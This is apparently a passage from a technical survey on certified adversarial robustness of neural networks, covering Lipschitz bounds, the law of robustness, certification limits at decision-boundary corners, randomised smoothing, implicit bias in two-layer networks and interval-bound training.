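Zhang and colleagues attribute the MaxMin network's 2.0% to its lack of depth. But that network was also much smaller. Zhang, Cai and colleagues counted 2.9 million operations per image for it and 82.7 million for the distance network. The distance networks and SortNets in the table had five or six layers, so the experiments did not test whether one hidden layer is enough in practice.

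SortNet's advantage over distance networks at 8/255 is doubtful. Its 40.39% is the best of eight runs. Its median was 40.08%, almost the same as the distance network's median of 40.06%, also from eight runs. At 2/255, SortNet's median was 56.47%, more than two points ahead of the distance network.

Newer training methods for ReLU networks have overtaken SortNet on three of these four tests. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports 98.53% and 93.98% on MNIST and 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its method reaches only 35.84%, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at that radius.

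## A right-angled corner: the extra capacity that certification costs

A network can be robust but too small for a certificate to prove it. The simplest example is a decision boundary with a right-angled corner, when the robustness radius is measured in Euclidean distance. Certifying every robust point near the corner takes more neurons than representing the boundary, and by existing theorems, robustness alone already requires large networks.

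### The law of robustness

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of inputs. Suppose a network with p parameters has a mean squared error on n training points that is below the noise level σ² by at least γ. With high probability, its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is then at least about

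(γ/σ) × √(nd/p),

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. To keep the Lipschitz constant at a fixed size, p must grow in proportion to nd. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The labels are partly random, and σ² is the average variance of a label given its input. Without noise, a small class of networks might happen to contain a smooth function that fits perfectly.
- The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and the output changes smoothly with them.
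- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. For some constant c, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)). Suitably scaled Gaussian data satisfy this.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L and random labels of −1 and +1. By isoperimetry, either the set of inputs where the function is near −1 or the set where it is near +1 has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The function therefore fits all n points with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, a network with p parameters can represent only about eᵖ noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

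The factor d depends on the assumption of isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops that assumption and obtains a bound of order √(n/p) for bounded data, under which a fixed Lipschitz constant requires only about n parameters. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) covers data with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds if p, times a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For much larger networks it weakens to about n√d/p, and Peter constructed data for which no stronger bound holds. A fixed Lipschitz constant then requires about n√d parameters instead of nd.

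Depth makes little difference. The general bound for a network with D layers has Dp in place of p, which seems to favour deep networks, but Bubeck and Sellke show that a logarithmic factor can replace D if the product of the layers' norms is polynomially bounded. The usual Lipschitz certificate requires that product to be small anyway.

Bubeck and Sellke also made what they called a highly speculative estimate for real images. If the 60,000 MNIST training images vary in only 15 to 150 effective dimensions, a robust network would need one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at three million. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

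### Robustness on new inputs

The law of robustness concerns the training data. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) compared the network size needed for robustness on training data with the size needed on new inputs. If the two classes are at least 2ε apart, a ReLU network with about Nd parameters can be robust at all N training points in d dimensions, for any radius below ε/2. Robustness on new inputs can require a network whose size is exponential in d, even when a linear classifier can separate the classes without error.

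The proof places points on a grid in d − 1 dimensions and gives each an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one label and slightly below ½ for the other. A linear classifier can simply read that coordinate, but an attacker can set it to exactly ½. A robust classifier must therefore work out the label from the grid position, and for some labellings this takes a number of parameters of order

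(1/(2ε)) to the power (d − 1)/6.

With ε = 0.1 and 784 inputs, that size is about 10⁹¹. Smaller networks have a robust error above a fixed constant, provided the data distribution puts non-negligible probability on every part of the grid. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the size is exponential in k instead, though the upper bound has an extra factor of log d in its exponent.

These bounds apply whether or not anyone certifies the network, and adding layers doesn't avoid them. But the proof only works when the labels have no pattern that a small network could use. The labels of photographs may well have such patterns, so the theorem does not show that robust image classifiers must be this large.

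### A corner that the certificate cannot follow

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, asked how much more capacity a network needs once it already has a robust boundary. Take two inputs, and let the class be 0 where both are negative and 1 elsewhere. The function

f(x) = max(x₁, x₂)

has the right sign everywhere, and two MaxMin neurons can compute it. Its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, so the certificate covers a point at radius ε if |f(x)| is at least ε.

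The boundary point nearest to (0.4, 0.4) is the corner at (0, 0), at a distance of 0.4 × √2 ≈ 0.57, so the classifier is robust at (0.4, 0.4) for a radius of 0.5. But f is only 0.4 at this point, so the certificate fails for that radius.

The points at distance ε from the boundary form straight lines along its two edges, joined by a quarter circle around the corner. The certificate's frontier, where f = ε, has a right angle in place of the quarter circle. The certificate covers none of the square of side ε between the corner and this frontier, although only the quarter disc inside the square is non-robust.

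With d inputs, the corresponding function is the largest of them, and the square becomes a d-dimensional cube. The truly non-robust share of the cube is

π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) × (1/2)ᵈ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| Dimensions | Share of the uncertified cube that is truly non-robust |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

In ten dimensions, nearly all the uncertified points in the cube are robust. The farthest of them is √10 × ε from the boundary, more than three times the required distance.

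Rewriting the network does not completely remove the problem. A piecewise-linear network has a piecewise-linear margin, so the set of points where the margin has a given value is also piecewise linear and can never match an arc exactly. Leino proves that any certifier with this restriction is incomplete for piecewise-linear networks, meaning that some boundaries have no network on which it certifies every robust point. Using the exact local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope near the input, does not help either.

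The obstacle also depends on the norm. In the maximum norm, the distance from any class 1 point to this boundary is max(x₁, x₂), so the same network has an exact certificate.

### Using the distance as the score

The Lipschitz certificate has no such limit if the network can compute curved functions. Leino's Theorem 2 states that any boundary a Lipschitz function can produce can also be produced by one whose certificate covers every robust point. The proof constructs this function by setting the predicted class's score to the distance from the input to the boundary, and every other class's score to 0.

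The margin then equals the distance to the boundary, so we only need to show that the difference between two scores has Lipschitz constant 1. Moving an input within one class changes its distance to the boundary by at most the distance moved. If two inputs have different classes, the segment between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the segment's length.

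For class 1 in the corner example, the distance is

√(ReLU(x₁)² + ReLU(x₂)²).

At (0.4, 0.4) this gives 0.57, the correct distance. For a general network, finding the distance to the boundary is as hard as exact certification. Training would therefore have to find a network whose output is close to that distance.

Leino proposes smooth activations for this purpose. They should also preserve the size of gradients, as MaxMin does, because otherwise the product of the layers' constants becomes a loose bound again.

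### A hundred times the neurons

A piecewise-linear network can still approximate the arc with many short edges. To see how many neurons this takes in practice, Leino generated two classes of points at least ε from a right-angled boundary, with some class 1 points curving closely around the corner. The experiment used a radius of 0.5 and MaxMin networks with one hidden layer.

Two neurons are enough to draw the ideal boundary, but not to certify all the points. A trained network with 20 neurons certified more points than the ideal two-neuron network, and one with 200 neurons certified nearly all. The smaller trained networks tended to widen the corner, which makes the boundary easier to certify but fits the data less well. Limited capacity can therefore lower ordinary accuracy as well as leave robust points uncertified.

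The extra capacity in this experiment was all width. With more depth, far fewer neurons are enough. Two hidden layers with two MaxMin neurons each can compute

max(x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/√2).

Each layer only rotates its two inputs and sorts them, so the product of the layers' constants is still 1. The boundary stays the same because the third term can be positive only if x₁ or x₂ is. At (0.4, 0.4) the output equals the exact distance to the boundary, about 0.57. The robust but uncertified share of the square falls from 21% to 4%, and a third layer of the same kind reduces it to 1%.

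This also works for corners in more dimensions. With 16 inputs, a network can combine them in pairs over four rounds, using three hidden layers per round. The resulting 12-layer network certifies a radius of at least 92% of the true distance for every class 1 point, while the plain maximum certifies as little as 25%.

The factor of 100 therefore describes what training achieved with one hidden layer, not a minimum. Leino trained no deeper networks, so these results don't show whether gradient descent would find the deeper solutions.

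Leino also worries that extra capacity may not help with new inputs. Training rewards a network for rounding its level curves only where a corner comes close to a training point. The network may then fail to certify a new input near another corner, even if the boundary there is correct and robust.

### Randomised smoothing

Adding noise to the input rounds the corners without any change to the network. Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common answer. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most common answers. As Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, explain, the smoothed classifier is robust for every Euclidean radius up to

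(s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The probabilities change smoothly with the input, even if the network is piecewise linear, so the certified frontier can curve. In the corner example with s = 0.25, the certified radius at (0.4, 0.4) rises from 0.4 to 0.69. But smoothing also moves the boundary into the region of class 0, so the certified radius at (−0.5, −0.5) falls from 0.5 to 0.42.

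In 2023, Leino noted that randomised smoothing clearly outperformed deterministic methods in certified accuracy, and suggested that its curved frontier might be one reason. But smoothing usually needs several thousand runs of the network per input, and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because it estimates the probabilities from samples.

The certificate is also a poor fit for the maximum norm, because the corners of a high-dimensional box are far from its centre. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, so covering the common maximum-norm radius of 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74. Even if the network gave the same answer on 99.87% of noisy copies, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.58 in every input, where inputs range from 0 to 1.

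### Larger networks and more images

Recent work has made Lipschitz networks much larger. Most of these networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve Euclidean distances and so keep the product of the layers' constants at 1. The difficulty is keeping a matrix orthogonal during training without too much computation. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build each matrix as

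W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and V can be any matrix with independent columns. W reverses every direction that the columns of V span and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged, so it is always orthogonal. Training can adjust V freely.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead update the orthogonal matrices directly, using small rotations that take little computation to approximate. They also replace convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. This let them train networks with up to two billion parameters.

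If capacity were the main obstacle, larger networks should certify more images. On CIFAR-10, the effect of network size depends on the amount of training data. The table shows certified accuracy at two Euclidean radii, with and without extra training images from a generative model. BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 108/255 |
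|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, making LipNeXt four times as large raised certified accuracy at the smaller radius but lowered it at the larger one. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, where a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. Generated images helped much more than extra size, raising BRONet's certified accuracy at the larger radius by 12 points without adding parameters. When LipNeXt was trained with generated images, doubling its size raised certified accuracy at both radii.

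On ImageNet, a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 without generated images. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 40.7% with two million generated images, up from 37.6% without them. Even the LipNeXt model has far fewer than the 10 billion parameters that Bubeck and Sellke estimated are needed, so these results do not test their estimate.

They also do not show whether corners are what limits these networks. Both designs end by pooling features with a Euclidean norm, which is a curved function, so the theorem about piecewise-linear networks does not strictly apply. When Lai and colleagues replaced a learned layer in an older design with this pooling, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.5 points at radius 36/255 and by 0.1 points at the two larger radii. They chose the pooling because it preserves norms, and the experiment did not isolate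 the effect of curvature.

### Data, architecture or training

Prach and Lampert tested more directly whether Lipschitz networks lack capacity. They trained two networks for 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10, without the usual random changes to the images. Both fitted the training set robustly. One, a piecewise-linear MaxMin network without convolutions, had certificates at radius 1 for almost all the training images. Neither capacity nor corners prevented certification on the training set, but both networks did much worse on test images.

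This pattern would occur if Leino's worry about new inputs were right, but also if the boundaries themselves were not robust near the test images. Attacks could help distinguish these explanations, because a successful attack on an uncertified image shows that the network is not robust there.

Architecture was not the main obstacle either. Prach and Lampert trained the same design twice, changing only the loss function. One version reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy with no certified accuracy, and the other reached 76.8% ordinary accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. More computation on the same data brought diminishing gains, but each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

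They also proved that the shortage of data can be extreme. Their example resembles the grid of Li and colleagues, with an arbitrary label for each corner of a cube and one tiny coordinate that reveals the label. With 50,000 training points and just 23 input coordinates, no learning method can reach an average robust accuracy of 51%, although a perfect robust classifier exists. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the corners and contains no information about the labels of the rest, so a larger network cannot make up for the missing data.

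CIFAR-10 has a milder form of this problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly, using differences too small for a robust classifier to rely on.

Lai and colleagues give a different explanation, arguing that a small Lipschitz constant limits how large the margins can be on all training points at once. Their theorem is too weak to establish this for CIFAR-10. Its lower bound on the average loss is an error rate minus several terms, one of which can be as large as twice the average norm of the images when the Lipschitz constant and the target margin are both 1. A uniformly grey image has a norm of about 28, so the lower bound is negative. However, their loss function, which puts less weight on points that already have large margins, raised BRONet's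 certified accuracy on ImageNet from 36.4% to 37.6% at radius 36/255.

### Depth and width at a billion parameters

Hu and colleagues also compared depth with width on 400 ImageNet classes, at radius 1. They enlarged networks of about 64 million parameters to roughly 16 times that size. Quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth of a narrower network from 8 to 128 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.8%, with no gain beyond 64 layers.

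With the total fixed at about a billion parameters, the best depth was 32 layers:

| Layers | Width | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 28.6% |
| 16 | 5,792 | 29.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 30.0% |
| 64 | 2,896 | 29.6% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 28.9% |

The differences are small, and some may be due to chance or training settings. The paper reports 26.8% for the network with 128 layers and width 2,048 in one comparison and 28.9% in the other. That 2.1-point gap is larger than the 1.4 points between the best and worst depths in the table.

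## What gradient descent provably reaches in two-layer networks

Even when a robust network exists, training may end at a different network that fits the data equally well. So far, researchers have proved where training ends only for very simple architectures, mostly ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer or depth-2 networks because they also count the output layer. Ordinary training can produce a fragile network of this kind even though a robust one exists. Training on interval bounds provably succeeds, but the proof covers only tiny perturbation radii.

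### What ordinary training prefers

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied networks of the form

N(x) = Σ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where the sign of N(x) is the predicted label. The loss at a training point x with label y is exp(−yN(x)) or the similar logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−yN(x))). This training has no robustness objective. It evaluates the loss only at the training points themselves, never at perturbed copies of them.

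The analysis uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so the weights grow without limit. Multiplying all weights and biases by the same positive number leaves every predicted label unchanged, so only the direction of the parameter vector θ matters. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show that this direction converges to a solution of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem

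minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point.

The KKT conditions extend the rule that a derivative is zero at a minimum to problems with constraints. A solution that satisfies them need not be the true minimum. Roughly, training tends toward small parameters that still give every training point a margin of at least 1. Researchers call a tendency toward some equally good fits over others an implicit bias.

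For a linear classifier, the smallest weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the training points. With a hidden layer, this is no longer true. In an example from Vardi and colleagues, there are d inputs and d training points. Point i has √d in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, and half the labels are +1. Two networks with one neuron per point, and output weights vⱼ = yⱼ, give every point an output equal to its label:

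- The first has wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d and bⱼ = −1. Each neuron is active only around its own point, and no perturbation shorter than √d/2 changes a label.
- The second has wⱼ = xⱼ/d and bⱼ = 0. Each point lies exactly on the edge of every other neuron's active region. Adding 4/d times the sum of all negative points to a positive point switches on all the negative neurons, which lowers the output from 1 to −1.

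That perturbation has length 2√2, about 2.8, for any d. With 784 inputs, the first network withstands any perturbation shorter than 14. But the second has smaller weights and biases, so it is a better solution to the margin problem.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues makes four assumptions about the data:

- All n training points lie at distance √d from the origin.
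- Each label makes up at least a share c of the points.
- The inner product of any two different points is at most p in absolute value.
- The number of points n is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

Under these assumptions, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions has a single vector z that fools it on all the training points. Subtracting z changes the predicted label of every positive point, and adding z changes that of every negative point. The length of z is at most a constant times

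√d / (c√n).

The number of neurons makes no difference. Yet a network with n neurons can fit the same data and withstand perturbations as large as a fixed fraction of √d.

The vector z is a small multiple of the sum of the positive points minus the sum of the negative points. By the KKT conditions, each neuron's weight vector is

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active at point i and 0 if it is inactive. At the edge it can be anything between. The coefficient λᵢ is never negative, and it is zero unless the output at point i is exactly yᵢ. The proof then has four steps:

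1. Every training point has an output of exactly +1 or −1. A point with a larger margin would have λᵢ = 0, so its output would have to come from the other points' terms. These points are nearly orthogonal to it, so one of them would need a very large coefficient. That point's own margin would then exceed 1, which would force its coefficient to be zero.
2. Subtract z from a positive point. This lowers the input to every neuron with a positive output weight, because positive points enter its weight vector with a plus sign and negative points with a minus sign. These neurons therefore add no more to the output than before.
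3. Subtracting z raises the input to every neuron with a negative output weight. Some of these neurons may be inactive at first, but their inputs are only slightly below zero, so a small part of z brings them all to zero or above.
4. The rest of z increases what these neurons subtract from the output. Together they must be strong enough to produce −1 at every negative point, so a multiple of order 1/(cn) is enough to lower the output from 1 to −1.

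The sum of n nearly orthogonal vectors of length √d has length of about √(nd). Multiplying this by 1/(cn) gives the formula for z.

When the points are exactly orthogonal, the two labels are equally common, and n = d/3, the constants in the proof imply that a perturbation of length about 8.7 moves an output from 1 to −1. A perturbation of length 4.6 brings it to zero. These lengths do not depend on d, whereas a robust network of the first kind withstands perturbations of length √d/2, which is 14 for 784 inputs and 28 for 3,072.

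For random points with 784 inputs, the limit on n allows only about five points. Photographs are also far from orthogonal because pixel values are never negative. In experiments, though, the same effect appeared with many more random points, up to about 31,600 for 1,000 inputs. A single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the labels of all points whose margin was within 10% of the smallest, and these made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely changed the length required.

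### Clusters and averaged features

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to large training sets and new inputs. The data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres at distance √d from the origin. A network with k neurons can withstand perturbations of size √d/8. But at any width, ordinary training leads to networks that classify new inputs correctly and fail under a perturbation of order √(d/k)/c, where c is now the smaller label's share of the clusters. By the law of robustness, a smooth fit needs many parameters, but here having many parameters does not make the trained network robust.

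The theorem applies only in very high dimensions. If the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1, its conditions require about 1.4 million inputs for just two clusters with orthogonal centres.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, trained only the first layer on similar data, from very small starting weights. They showed that after a finite number of gradient descent steps, all neurons with a positive output weight point towards the average of the positive cluster centres, and the others towards the average of the negative ones. Such a network reacts to changes in all k directions at once. A robust network has neurons that each respond to one centre, so a perturbation along the other directions has little effect. The proof requires the number of inputs to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰.

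More detailed labels can prevent this averaging. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that training the network to predict the cluster, then grouping the clusters into two classes, gives a classifier that is robust at a radius proportional to √d. With these labels, gradient descent is biased towards the robust solution. The labels alone do not guarantee robustness, since another network predicts the clusters almost perfectly without being robust.

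A different activation may also help. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) proposes multiplying the ReLU's output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weight vector. A neuron then responds weakly to inputs that point in a different direction, which encourages it to align with a single cluster. With 100 clusters whose centres have length 1, a classifier that averages them fails against perturbations of size 0.1, while one that keeps them separate withstands perturbations up to about 0.71. In 2024 it was only a conjecture that training finds these two classifiers. Li, Pan and colleagues proved the part about the ReLU in a slightly different setting. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) reports that Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds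 robust networks with the new activation.

All these theorems concern networks with one hidden layer, but there is some experimental evidence for deeper ones. Li, Pan and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, to sort MNIST and CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes. Networks trained on all ten class labels withstood PGD attacks better than networks trained only on the two group labels. This fits the theory, but the experiment does not show that averaging caused the difference, and it measured empirical robustness rather than certified accuracy.

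### A robust limit that training approaches slowly

The implicit bias can also favour robustness. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a network with two ReLUs and two training points, −1 with label −1 and 1 with label +1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and both gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent converge to it. During training, the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator settles at a value that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. In about 10% of the runs that fitted both points, the numerator settled at 1 or more. If it settles at 1 and the step size is 0.05, the boundary comes within 0.1 of the optimum after roughly 440,000 steps, but getting within 0.01 takes more than 10⁴³ steps.

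Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow. That is true for reaching a nearly perfect margin, but a boundary 0.1 from the optimum still has 90% of the best possible margin. Slow convergence also matters for theorems about KKT solutions, which describe a limit that training approaches but never reaches. Vardi and colleagues got close to this limit in their experiments only by repeatedly raising the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰.

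### Training on interval bounds

Gradient flow on a loss that uses interval bounds can reach a network with robustness certificates for all the training data. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved this in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. The weights start at random, and training changes only the first layer. For each training point, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound uᵢ on the label times the output. Training minimises the sum of ln(1 + exp(−uᵢ)), and every point has a certificate once this sum is below ln 2.

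The proof tracks how the bounds change during training:

duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ / (1 + exp(uⱼ)),

where Hᵢⱼ is the inner product of the gradients of uᵢ and uⱼ with respect to the weights. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix H stays above a fixed positive number, the loss falls exponentially. In a very wide network, each neuron has to move only slightly, so few neurons switch on or off and H stays close to its starting value.

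Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of H at the start, averaged over the random weights. It is positive if no input in one training point's box is a multiple of an input in another's. For n training points with d inputs each, training then succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the radius ε is at most of order

δ²λ² / (d²·⁵n⁴)

and the number of neurons is at least of order

( d¹·⁵n⁴ / (δ²λ² − εd²·⁵n⁴) )².

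These formulas leave out constants and a second, weaker condition on the radius. The printed theorem has a plus sign in the width formula and some different powers, but its proof leads to the versions given here.

Both conditions are extremely restrictive. For 100 images of 784 pixels, a success probability of 90%, and λ at its largest possible value, about d/2, the radius must be below about 10⁻¹², ignoring constants. That is far smaller than one grey level in an image file, which is 0.004. Even at radius zero, the network needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ neurons.

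Making the network wider does not remove the limit on the radius. The proof requires H to stay close to its starting value, and it can guarantee this for a time that grows with the square root of the width. But the interval bounds at the start of training also get looser with the square root of the width, so training takes correspondingly longer to tighten them.

Wang, Shi and colleagues also trained such networks to tell the digits 2 and 5 apart. At radius 0.04, the certified training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 neurons. At larger radii, training got stuck at an error close to 50%, no better than guessing. They kept the radius fixed instead of raising it gradually from zero, so the experiment does not show whether one hidden layer is too weak for this task or whether training failed to find a suitable network.

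The convergence theorem is compatible with the one-hidden-layer limit for n alternating points on a line. That limit applies only at radii above about 2/(n − 5) and only to outputs of exactly −1 and +1, while the theorem covers far smaller radii, which shrink like 1/n⁴, and requires only the right sign. The theorem also excludes points on a line, because it does not allow inputs that are multiples of each other, and any two positive numbers are. Without biases, the network is linear for positive inputs, so it could not fit alternating labels there.

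*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses gradient flow on an adversarial loss for a linear transformer, a simplified form of the architecture behind language models, rather than for a two-layer network. Under certain assumptions, training only the last layer leads to the best possible robust classifier. The loss is convex in that layer's weights, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In a ReLU network, the loss is not in general convex in the hidden layers' weights.

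### Robust and fragile networks close together

A robust network and a fragile one can both have zero loss even when all their weights and biases are arbitrarily close. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues prove this in Theorem 1 of *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023). The theorem is about networks that minimise the loss, not the path that gradient descent takes.

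Here is their construction with 100 inputs. Half the data, with label 1, lie at the corners of a cube, where every coordinate is −0.1 or 0.1. The rest, with label 0, lie at distance 1 from the origin and have at least one coordinate beyond ±0.2. A network with 200 hidden neurons computes

−Σ [ReLU(κxᵢ − κr) + ReLU(−κxᵢ − κr)]

and answers 1 if the result is zero, which means that every coordinate lies between −r and r. The number κ can be any positive number and does not affect the answers.

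With r = 0.1 or r = 0.15, the network classifies all the data correctly, including new samples. But with r = 0.1, the corners lie exactly on the decision boundary, so any tiny random perturbation changes the answer there unless it moves every coordinate inwards, which has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With r = 0.15, no perturbation shorter than 0.05 changes any answer. The two networks have the same weights, and their biases differ by 0.05κ, which can be arbitrarily small.

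The two networks are close because a small κ shrinks all their weights and biases together, but one network's biases are still 50% larger than the other's. The same rescaling would bring any two ReLU networks of the same shape close together if their answers depend only on the sign of the output.

More importantly, the ordinary loss is zero for both networks, so minimizing it does not favor the robust one. Bastounis and colleagues add that small weights or a small Lipschitz constant before the final threshold do not help either. They suggest adversarial training as a possible remedy, but warn that checking all perturbations can take too much computation in high dimensions.

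Interval bounds are enough to distinguish the networks in this example. They certify the network with r = 0.15 at every data point for any maximum-norm radius below 0.05, because every ReLU stays at 0 at the corners and at least one ReLU has a positive lower bound at the other points. The network with r = 0.1 cannot be certified at any corner because it is not robust there.

A network with certificates for all the available data may still not be robust at new inputs. Bastounis and colleagues move a few of the 2¹⁰⁰ corners outwards, onto the boundary of the robust network. A sample of realistic size will almost certainly contain none of the moved corners, so every sampled point can have a certificate even though the network is fragile at those corners.

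## Why training with tighter bounds gives worse certified networks

The proof that interval training succeeds covers only tiny radii, but in practice interval training works at much larger ones. At those radii it often gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter bounds, which is called the paradox of certified training. The main explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss harder for gradient descent to minimise. Smoothing the loss improves training with tighter bounds at small radii, but at large radii this approach has not clearly beaten interval-based methods.

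### Five relaxations on one network

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network, which has two hidden layers, with five different relaxations. Two of them were intervals and CROWN. The other three work as follows, where l and u are the bounds on a ReLU's input v:

- DeepZ keeps the ReLU between two parallel lines, λv and λv − λl, with slope λ = u/(u − l).
- hBox uses the interval from 0 to u for a ReLU that may switch, and treats every other ReLU exactly.
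- CROWN-IBP (R) bounds the hidden neurons with intervals and only the output with CROWN.

To measure tightness, they tried to certify a normally trained network on the test images at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07. The tightness score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Dividing it by 0.07 gives the average certified accuracy over those radii, which is about 10% for intervals and 48% for CROWN.

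They then trained a new network with each relaxation and certified it with the same relaxation at radius 0.3:

| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

All five did far better than adversarial training. After adversarial training, the best of these certifiers could prove only 11.9% of the images robust at this radius.

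### Which shortfalls must come from training

Jovanović and colleagues proved (Theorem 1) that, with a perfect optimiser, a relaxation that is always tighter than another can never do worse. This applies to hBox, which is always at least as tight as intervals. When they certified the interval-trained network with hBox, they again got 86.8%, so there are weights on which hBox certifies that share of the images, but training with hBox reached only 83.7%. On a dense network with four hidden layers, the gap was much larger, with 74.0% for interval training and 57.0% for hBox training.

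The theorem doesn't cover CROWN and DeepZ, because they are tighter than intervals on most networks but not on all. On the interval-trained network, CROWN certified only 46.7% of the images and DeepZ 12.4%. (These two column headings are swapped in the paper's table, as a comparison with its main results shows.) The best network for CROWN could in principle be worse than the best for intervals, so we need more evidence to attribute CROWN's shortfall to the optimiser.

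### Bounds that jump

Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. One is discontinuity: with some relaxations, a tiny change in a weight can make a bound jump. Their smallest example has one input x between −1 and 1 and one adjustable weight w:

output = ReLU(x + w) + 1.

For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. The ReLU's input ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. CROWN uses 0 as the ReLU's lower line when at least half of this range is below zero (w ≤ 0), and x + w otherwise.

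- If w is at most 0, the lower line is 0 and the bound on the output is 1.
- If w is above 0, the lower line is x + w. Its smallest value is w − 1, so the bound is w.

As w passes 0, CROWN's bound drops from 1 to almost 0, although the true minimum doesn't change. CROWN uses the line that makes the relaxed region smaller, which here gives a worse bound on the output. Interval bounds give the correct value of 1 on both sides.

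Just below w = 0, the bound is flat, so its gradient does not reflect the drop. If other parts of the loss push w upwards, gradient descent can step past the drop, and the gradient on the other side may lead it to a worse solution.

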